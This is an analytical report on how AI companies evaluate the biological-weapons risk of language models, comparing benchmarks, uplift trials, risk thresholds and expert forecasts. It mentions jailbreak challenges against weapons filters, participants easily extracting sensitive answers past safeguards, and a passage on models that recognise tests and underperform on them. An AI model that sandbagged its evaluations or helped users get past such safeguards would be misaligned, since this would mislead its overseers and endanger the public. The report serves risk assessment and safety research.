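Anthropic measured how well Opus 4 answered questions, how far it got through the virology tasks, and how much better people planned with its help. The company judged how much weight to give each result and whether the added risk that Deloitte's experts described was large enough to matter. It also had to judge what the results meant outside the test, and wrote in the system card that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift" and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

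The limits were partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI analysed eight developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and could not tell where the planning trial's limits came from. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, so a limit of five times that score would be 125%. Anthropic had published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores. Secrecy about weapons explains some of this, but Epoch AI doubted that it explained all of it, since publishing the range of scores poses little danger.

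Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) admits more broadly that the possibility of AI helping individuals to obtain and use such weapons was "not yet empirically established", and that nobody could quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics. Anthropic imposed the restriction, but its statement is very close to step 2 of the critics' argument.

Anthropic released the model with safeguards. Separate AI systems monitored questions and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of content about weapons. Anthropic added slower checks for attempts to get around the blocks, rewards for people who reported such methods, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. It could exempt vetted users with a legitimate need. The blocks were meant to prevent sustained help over weeks or months, which the company thought a novice would need, not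 to stop people from looking up single facts.

Anthropic had measured the safeguards better than the danger. In a public challenge with an earlier version of the blocking system, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The system protecting Opus 4 was different, so these figures do not apply to it directly.

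Anthropic had also begun work on the stricter standard when its latest model, Sonnet 3.7, did not require it, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). With the safeguards largely built, acting on a borderline result took less additional work. Anthropic kept the option of removing them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### What the written tests ask

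SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, created the Virology Capabilities Test. The questions are about solving practical problems in virology experiments, often with a picture. The writers chose problems whose answers depend on experience and are hard to find on the internet. In the version Anthropic used, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

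The expert virologists, who had internet access, averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, at about 52%.

A model that scores twice as high as the experts is not necessarily twice as good at virology. The experts do laboratory work for a living and still missed nearly four in five questions, so the strictly marked test must measure something narrower than the ability to do that work. The result does show that models can give written advice on practical problems at a level that used to require a specialist.

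Protocol-troubleshooting tests are usually easier. In ProtocolQA, one of the biology tests from the research organization FutureHouse, writers introduce an error into a published laboratory procedure and ask the model to find it. Epoch AI doubts that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in practice. An attacker could also look up the correct procedure. Epoch AI's researchers thought a third common test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, was more like a science quiz than a measure of practical skill.

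When Epoch AI examined developers' biological evaluations in 2025, automatically marked questions of these kinds made up about 40% of Anthropic's, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The rest included longer tasks, red-teaming and trials with people. These resemble the real danger more closely, but the companies published less about them, so outsiders mostly had to trust the companies' descriptions.

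### The stages no test covers

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and find that existing tests concentrate on planning and on the knowledge needed to enhance the agent. There is no agreed way to test how much AI helps with turning the agent into a usable form or delivering it. A working weapon requires both of these stages, and much of the difficulty in them is physical.

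The main criticism of the tests' content is that developers are measuring help with the part of the work that was already easiest. This follows if Peppin and colleagues are right that physical obstacles stop most people.

People who study these obstacles often refer to tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words. Some of it is manual, such as the feel for handling living cells, which comes only with practice and can't be measured by a written test. Norwood, a sceptic quoted by Epoch AI, argues that design cannot replace repeated testing in the real world, and calls the transition to the physical world "a significant pinch point". Laboratories are a similar obstacle, because they are expensive to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed.

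Epoch AI accepts that the tests barely address these objections but thinks the sceptics may overstate them. Some tacit knowledge involves recognizing what has gone wrong and deciding what to try next, which the Virology Capabilities Test does measure. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses list manual skill as one obstacle among several. Many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

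Other researchers argue that the barrier is lower than people assume. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis which found that current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The analysis concerned the quality of the guidance and does not show that a novice could follow it. They also describe AI-written instructions that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. When a robot does the handling, a written test covers more of the work, so the stages it misses may matter less over time.

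In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic said it was uncertain how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theoretical knowledge, and that it had funded longer studies to find out.

### How a test can rule danger out

A test that covers only the early stages can still be useful. If a model cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work, it probably cannot guide a novice through that work. Epoch AI replies to the critics that poor results are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are highly ambiguous.

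Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 dangerous models and 50 of every 100 harmless ones would pass a written test. A failure is then ten times as common among harmless models (50 against 5), so it is strong evidence of safety. A pass is only 1.9 times as common among dangerous models (95 against 50), so it is weak evidence of danger. Statisticians call 1.9 the likelihood ratio of a pass.

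This reply shows that a proxy can justify releasing a model that fails the test without justifying restrictions on one that passes. The reply also depends on some models failing. As AI improves, harmless models pass too, and researchers call a test saturated when nearly every model passes it. If 99 of every 100 harmless models and all the dangerous ones pass, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.01, and a pass is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous.

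"Saturated" has two meanings in this debate, which can make the sources seem to disagree. Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded the experts' average, so the test could no longer clear a model. Anterola and colleagues call the same test unsaturated because the best models still get about half the questions wrong. The test can still show which of two models is better at virology, but it stopped working as a rule-out test at Anthropic's chosen threshold before Opus 4 existed.

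Some policies require safeguards unless the developer can rule danger out. Under such a policy, once the easy tests are saturated, meaning that every new model passes them, they push all new models towards restrictions, even if none is dangerous. Critics can fairly say that a result all models share is no reason to restrict one in particular. But the developer has also lost its evidence that the model is incapable, and has no equally cheap replacement.

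Epoch AI found no strong evidence in the existing tests that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but it still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating the stricter safeguards for Opus 4. This reading is reasonable, although the Virology Capabilities Test contributed little to the decision. The virology tasks, the planning trial and Deloitte's report did more to distinguish Opus 4 from earlier models.

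Failure on a test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model that recognizes a test may underperform on it, and recent models recognize tests more often. A model can also score low because the developer gave it too little time or too few tools. Either kind of low score would be falsely reassuring, which is a problem for people who want fewer restrictions as well as for those who want more.

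### Thresholds at three companies

With easy tests no longer able to clear a model, the wording of the threshold matters more. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording that was in force in spring 2026, summarized here:

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Significantly helps actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to obtain and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
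| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats ("High") | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering work without human intervention ("Critical") |
| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale | None published |

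The lower thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, while the other two describe what a model can help people do. If a model could help novices but few of them were likely to try, it could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google's.

OpenAI compares new models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for Opus 4, so their thresholds may not measure marginal risk. If a competitor has already published an equally capable model, a new one may add little danger but still count as a large improvement on the tools of 2021. OpenAI's policy addresses this separately by considering other developers' behaviour when it assesses risk.

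All three companies rely on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used subjective terms with no measurable condition. Most also left themselves discretion over major actions such as pausing development. Such wording makes it hard for an outsider to predict a decision or show afterwards that it was wrong.

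OpenAI applied precautionary safeguards to GPT-5 in a decision much like Anthropic's on Opus 4. The company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold, but treated it as High. It put GPT-5.5 in the same category in April 2026. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The companies use different tests and wording, so these decisions do not show which models were more dangerous.

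In 2025, Epoch AI found no published information about biological risk evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A company that doesn't test its models will never find that one has crossed a threshold, so restrictions under voluntary policies fall on the developers that do test. This is unfair to those developers, and better tests would not fix it.

### From fixed tests to overall judgement

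According to Anterola and colleagues, the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold. It instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic makes this argument for each model in its system card.

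In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that month, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" about whether a model passes even its lower threshold. It found the upper threshold too broad. Read literally, that threshold covered significant help that many models already gave, but Anthropic thought this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address. It decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper threshold and said it would probably revise the wording.

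Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. By September the company was asking whether a model could functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop such weapons. This looks harder to satisfy than the old wording, "significantly help". It may describe the danger better, but Anthropic made the change after models had arguably met the old threshold. Here the evaluators' judgement made a finding of danger less likely, so the complaint that these thresholds rest on intuition is not always a reason for fewer restrictions.

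Claude Mythos 5 and its successors, released later in 2026, came closer to the upper threshold. Anthropic sells each as two products with the same weights: Claude Fable for the public, with strong biology safeguards, and Claude Mythos for vetted users, with looser ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the upper threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons.

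*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic nevertheless introduced protections aimed at both levels. It proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. These would at least name the grey area where developers already make many of their decisions, but someone would still have to judge whether a bottleneck had become smaller.

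Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 states that the model has the lower-level ability, which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. The company held "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the upper level, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Those safeguards can change without a new finding about the threshold. Anthropic had already cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between public and vetted access for the models released in November.

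OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly even though it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest rating and one that none of its earlier models had reached. At the leading companies, crossing a threshold has mostly affected the conditions under which people can use a model.

The finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the upper threshold rested heavily on human judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short but objects to how few people were involved. The evaluations may have drawn on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated RNA-design test, the reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the resources the model did, so its score may have been too low. Anthropic had given outside groups a version of the model to examine for other dangers,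 such as the risks of autonomous action, but it disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons.

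## Controlled trials of AI help with biology

The danger lies in what a person could do with a model's help, which a written test of the model alone does not measure. Researchers can measure that help with an uplift trial. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group a model and the internet and the other only the internet, and set both the same task. Random assignment should make the groups about equally talented and experienced, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

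An uplift trial is the closest available check on whether a model's score on a written test predicts anything outside the test. If a model that outscores virologists on paper also makes novices competent in a laboratory, the score is informative. But a trial is still a proxy, because researchers use harmless organisms, supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to find and equip, and leave out the later stages of an attack. A trial can show whether a high score goes with real help in the laboratory, but not how often such help would lead to an attack.

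### Early trials on paper

In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial of 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology. They answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the answers on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

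The dispute over this study was about where to set that line. OpenAI had measured several outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one passes the 5% line by luck. OpenAI therefore used a stricter line. (With ten outcomes, the simplest correction lowers it from 5% to 0.5%.) The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction hid a real effect, and OpenAI acknowledged that the experts' gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. Such a correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, which is a drawback in a test for danger. Either way, the gain was less than one point out of ten.

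The same year, the research institute RAND published a red-team study in which 36 people, working in small teams, planned a large biological attack. Some teams had one of two language models, and the rest had only the internet. Teams with one model produced slightly worse plans than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other produced slightly better ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few plans to compare, only a very large difference could have been. The plans had flaws that made them extremely unlikely to succeed. RAND's teams used public versions of the models, which often refused to answer, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together. OpenAI had given its experts a research version that refused less.

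### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic's 2025 planning trial with Claude Opus 4 showed a much larger gain. Participants averaged 25% with the internet alone and about 63% with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials like this one had only 8 to 10 participants. If one person in a control group of ten had scored 25 points lower, the group's average would have dropped to 22.5% and the ratio between the two groups' averages would have risen from 2.53 to 2.81, just above Anthropic's limit of 2.8.

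Anthropic also ran trials with trained biologists. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, experts with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written task about reconstructing a virus when they had the model as when they had only the internet. In 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a trial with 33 doctorate-level biologists. Those who had a model earned 64% of the available marks, against 37% for the others. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

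In a small 2025 trial, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Those given an AI model did slightly worse than those without one, partly because it gave them false information, though the difference was not significant.

In all of these trials, judges marked what people wrote, and nobody tried to carry out a plan. A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one mistake that would ruin the experiment.

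### A fourfold gain on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, ran a longer study with eight sets of difficult computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills typically did one long task each, with or without models. Participants could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

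Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the task sets, Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had only the internet, and novices with models did better on three. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

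The multiple compares two low scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices still got most of the answers wrong. The study tested answers to set problems, and only ten people did all the written ones, so it doesn't support Scale AI's broad claim that a model can in some cases replace years of studying biology with hours.

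The models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people used the models badly. It also limits what the study can show about written tests. When the task is to answer questions on a screen, a novice can pass on the model's answer, so the trial is close to being another test of the model. One would expect a fourfold gain from giving people with little knowledge of biology a tool that already scores well on biology questions. Laboratory work is a more independent check, because the novice has to turn the advice into something that works.

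### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at such a check in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The task, which took about three days, was to put a piece of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, which the body makes into insulin.

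On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the o1 group would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Most of the failures in both groups came on the second day, when participants had to grow a colony of the bacteria and switch on production of the protein.

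Romero-Severson and colleagues also let experts help anyone who got stuck, which blurred the difference between the groups. They considered the task too easy to show uplift well, because people without AI could mostly complete it. In an earlier set-up, a model that could handle video and speech repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The team concluded that trials like theirs should focus on describing how people use the models and where they fail, because trials with so few participants can't reach statistical significance.

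### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. It randomly gave 77 of them both internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 got only internet access.

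Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. After learning to measure small volumes of liquid, participants had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth (cell culture), assemble two rings of DNA (molecular cloning), and produce a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The staff told participants the goals but not the methods, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also included useless ones. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

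The main endpoint, the outcome by which the team had decided beforehand to judge the trial, was completing cell culture, cloning and virus production. In the model group 5.2% did so, against 6.6% of the internet group. These percentages stand for four people and five people. The other counts below follow from the rates and ratios that Hong and colleagues report:

| Task | Succeeded with models (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates |
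|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a 5.9% probability that chance alone would favour the models by that much. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. This result deserves some caution because the team tested several outcomes without correcting for their number, and leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created.

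People with models also got further into the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the model group. The model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average. These results are weaker evidence than the main endpoint because the team chose some of the measures after seeing the data, but they point fairly consistently towards a modest benefit.

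### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is the chance that it will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. The actual rates were far lower, so the main comparison depended on the nine people who completed the tasks.

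Five people in the internet group succeeded. Under the test the team used, the difference would have been significant only if at least 13 people in the model group had succeeded. Ten successes, about twice the internet group's rate, would not have been significantly different.

If the true rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, the trial had an 80% chance of a significant result only if models raised the rate to about 22%, more than triple. If models doubled the rate, the chance was less than one in three. Hong and colleagues' own calculation is a little more favourable, giving the trial a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%, but it still means the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

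"No significant effect" therefore means that the trial could not distinguish the effect from zero. For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. If 20 out of 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 28 could do it with models, with an interval of about 15 to 52. The team chose this analysis after the trial, when it was clear that few people had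 finished, so it is less convincing than a planned result, but it summarizes the trial better than the comparison of four people with five.

The trial did rule out the sort of effect many people feared. If the model group had reached the planned 40%, about 31 people in it would have completed the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which is about as much as the numbers support.

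### What the contrast does for the critics

The computer study found a fourfold gain, and the laboratory trial found perhaps a 1.4-fold gain. Both used largely the same generation of models, so the age of the models does not explain the difference. The participants and tasks differed, and the two uncertainty intervals just meet at about 2.6. Even so, the results most naturally suggest that models help novices much more with answering questions than with doing experiments.

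Active Site's trial is the best experimental evidence the critics have. They say nobody has shown that test scores predict harm, and here a high score was not matched by a large gain even in harmless laboratory work. The models available to participants included Claude Opus 4 without its filters. Anthropic had put that model under stricter safeguards weeks earlier, partly because of the planning trial. The laboratory trial suggests that the planning score overstated what novices could do at the bench, although marks for a plan and success rates in the laboratory are different measures.

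However, the critics need more evidence than this to conclude that test scores and laboratory help are unrelated. Active Site tested one generation of models, all with high scores, and nobody has run the same trial with much weaker or much stronger ones. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know whether blood pressure predicts strokes needs patients with different blood pressures. Laboratory uplift may rise with test scores but start later. In that case, a score would be a fairly good warning of future danger even though it measured present danger poorly.

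The trial also does not support the claim that the models of 2025 were harmless. Its results are compatible with a 1.4-fold or even a 2.6-fold increase, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much uplift is meaningful.

### Newer models and better users

One reply to the critics is that the models have improved since the summer of 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks for molecular cloning, the one task on which the model group did worse. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, which is a computational problem.

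The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so the rest had seemed to lack manual skill. If the task was feasible for only the 29, the success rate at the bench was 41% instead of 21%. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better.

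This weakens the claim that the need for hands-on skill is what protects the public. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better advice could prevent them, and models' advice has been improving faster than novices' lab skills. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so the lab work remained an obstacle even for them.

Newer models are not reliable at cloning either. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can design complete cloning experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the 50 tasks that required a full protocol, and 14 of them remained unsolved after ten attempts each. The models mostly knew the necessary facts but failed to combine the steps into a working design. These tasks are probably harder than Active Site's task, which was a simplified version of real cloning, so both results can be right. A novice would also have trouble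 telling which of ten attempts was correct.

Another reply is that the novices used the models badly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although photographs of unhealthy cells are an obvious thing to show a model. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and their confidence that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A determined attacker with more practice might get more out of the same models.

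This objection has some merit, but the data give it only limited support. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more pictures. Those comparisons are also imprecise, and people who are struggling may ask more questions. The lower thresholds in developers' policies concern novices, and trials should measure how models affect ordinary novices, including those who use them poorly. If attackers are likely to be unusually good at using AI, trials should recruit participants who are too, or train participants for longer.

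### The missing trial with experts

Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices. They already have the manual skills, can recognize bad advice, and may need help only with an unfamiliar technique. Chan and colleagues suggest that even people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', although neither gain was statistically significant.

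Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of trained biologists working with and without AI in a wet lab. Anthropic's expert trials went no further than written protocols. The upper thresholds described in the last section concern experts and well-supported teams, so at that level developers have no laboratory results from people to justify either imposing a restriction or leaving one out.

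Such a trial would be hard to run. Experts are expensive and difficult to recruit, and they differ so much in ability that a trial would need many of them or would have to test each one with and without a model. If most of them could do the task unaided, there would be little room for improvement. A task new and difficult enough to challenge them might come uncomfortably close to dangerous research.

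### A standing series of trials

In an essay for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, proposes using laboratory trials to validate cheaper written tests. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but a rigorous trial takes months. Four new frontier models appeared during the Active Site trial alone. Righetti therefore suggests running laboratory trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, so that developers can use the validated tests on every model in between.

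The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. He thinks staffing is a greater constraint than money, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. AI companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because trials with experts will take longer to get right.

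Several trials comparing scores on a written test with uplift in the laboratory would address the complaint about unvalidated proxies. If uplift rose with the scores, developers would have a reason to act on them. Otherwise, they would have a reason to drop the test. Critics who ask for evidence and developers who say they lack it should both want these trials.

Trials of the same size would answer the question slowly, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need around 280 people in each group, nearly four times as many as Active Site had. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of an uplift that would change the overall assessment, and a rise from 6.6% to about 22% is roughly the smallest the existing design could reliably detect. Detecting smaller effects would require larger groups or an endpoint that more people reach. Righetti says that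 adding a model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there, but comparing models means dividing the participants among them, which reduces the power of each comparison. Two trials a year would produce only four results in two years, and the models would have changed each time.

The interval between trials is also a problem. Righetti accepts that a company might run a higher risk for a few months before a trial shows that its safeguards are too weak. He considers this tolerable only if the company can then tighten them, which rules out irreversible releases. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because the filters used against biological misuse probably took months to develop. METR published his essay in February 2026. The main new evidence since then on AI help in a wet lab is Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of data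 from the same 153 people.

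## Expert forecasts and risk models

When no laboratory trial exists, developers rely on the judgement of specialists, such as the Deloitte staff who assessed Claude Opus 4. Critics object that the resulting thresholds are only evaluators' intuitions in official form. One way to test how good such intuitions are is to have people record numerical forecasts before anyone knows the result.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

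The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, did this for Active Site's trial. It surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted what share of novices would complete the three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

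| Group | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the superforecasters and the virologists.

Every group of forecasters expected too much of the models. The upper end of the 95% interval for the model group's true success rate is about 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was too high. Their forecast of 8% for the internet group was about right. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off in both columns, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may help more than knowledge of the field, but they don't draw a firm conclusion from one trial, and the differences between the groups were not statistically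 significant.

The virologists' forecasts look better if one compares the two columns. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it. The trial was too small to distinguish between these two effects for the core tasks, but its estimate across all five tasks, a factor of 1.42, is closer to the virologists' forecast.

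Experts overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory with a model's help. This error supports the critics, because a developer that restricts a model based on a written test assumes that a model that does well on the test will also help people in the laboratory. Active Site's planning figures were also too high.

The institute also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from a laboratory accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

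That is a small change after a result that surprised most of them, but it may be reasonable because novices in a laboratory account for only part of a risk that also includes accidents and skilled attackers. The forecasters still thought such trials mattered. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% succeeded without them, their median forecast rose to 0.7%. It rose to 1.3% if half the novices succeeded. These answers show that their beliefs are consistent, but nobody has observed the outbreaks needed to test whether those beliefs are right.

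The 15 people who predicted the trial best also did not differ much from the others on the larger risk. Their median estimate for the outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone else, and a quarter of them put it above 0.7%.

### What experts thought a virology score would mean

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to connect a test score with harm. In this survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated how that risk would change under 13 assumptions about what AI models could do.

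In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when experts were asked to assume that models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect a model to reach that score until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 with teams of virologists and found that it had already reached the score by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most participants expected. These experts underestimated the pace of AI, whereas respondents to the trial survey expected too much of the models. The experts also considered the virology score alarming, but models that had reached it gave novices modest help at most.

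The trial survey also casts doubt on the five-fold jump. Models had passed the virology score by then, so the 2025 experts' conditional forecast would suggest a figure nearer 1.5%, but the new panel's median was 0.3%, the same as the 2025 baseline. The panels and questions differed a little, and the later respondents may have been counting on developers' safeguards. The 2025 survey also asked participants to imagine models reaching that score by early 2026, which would have meant to most of them that AI was advancing much faster than they thought. Some of the jump may reflect alarm at that speed rather than at the models' skill in virology.

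The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the trial survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, those figures imply five and 1,000 expected deaths a year, respectively. A burdensome rule could look wasteful under the lower estimate and worthwhile under the higher one.

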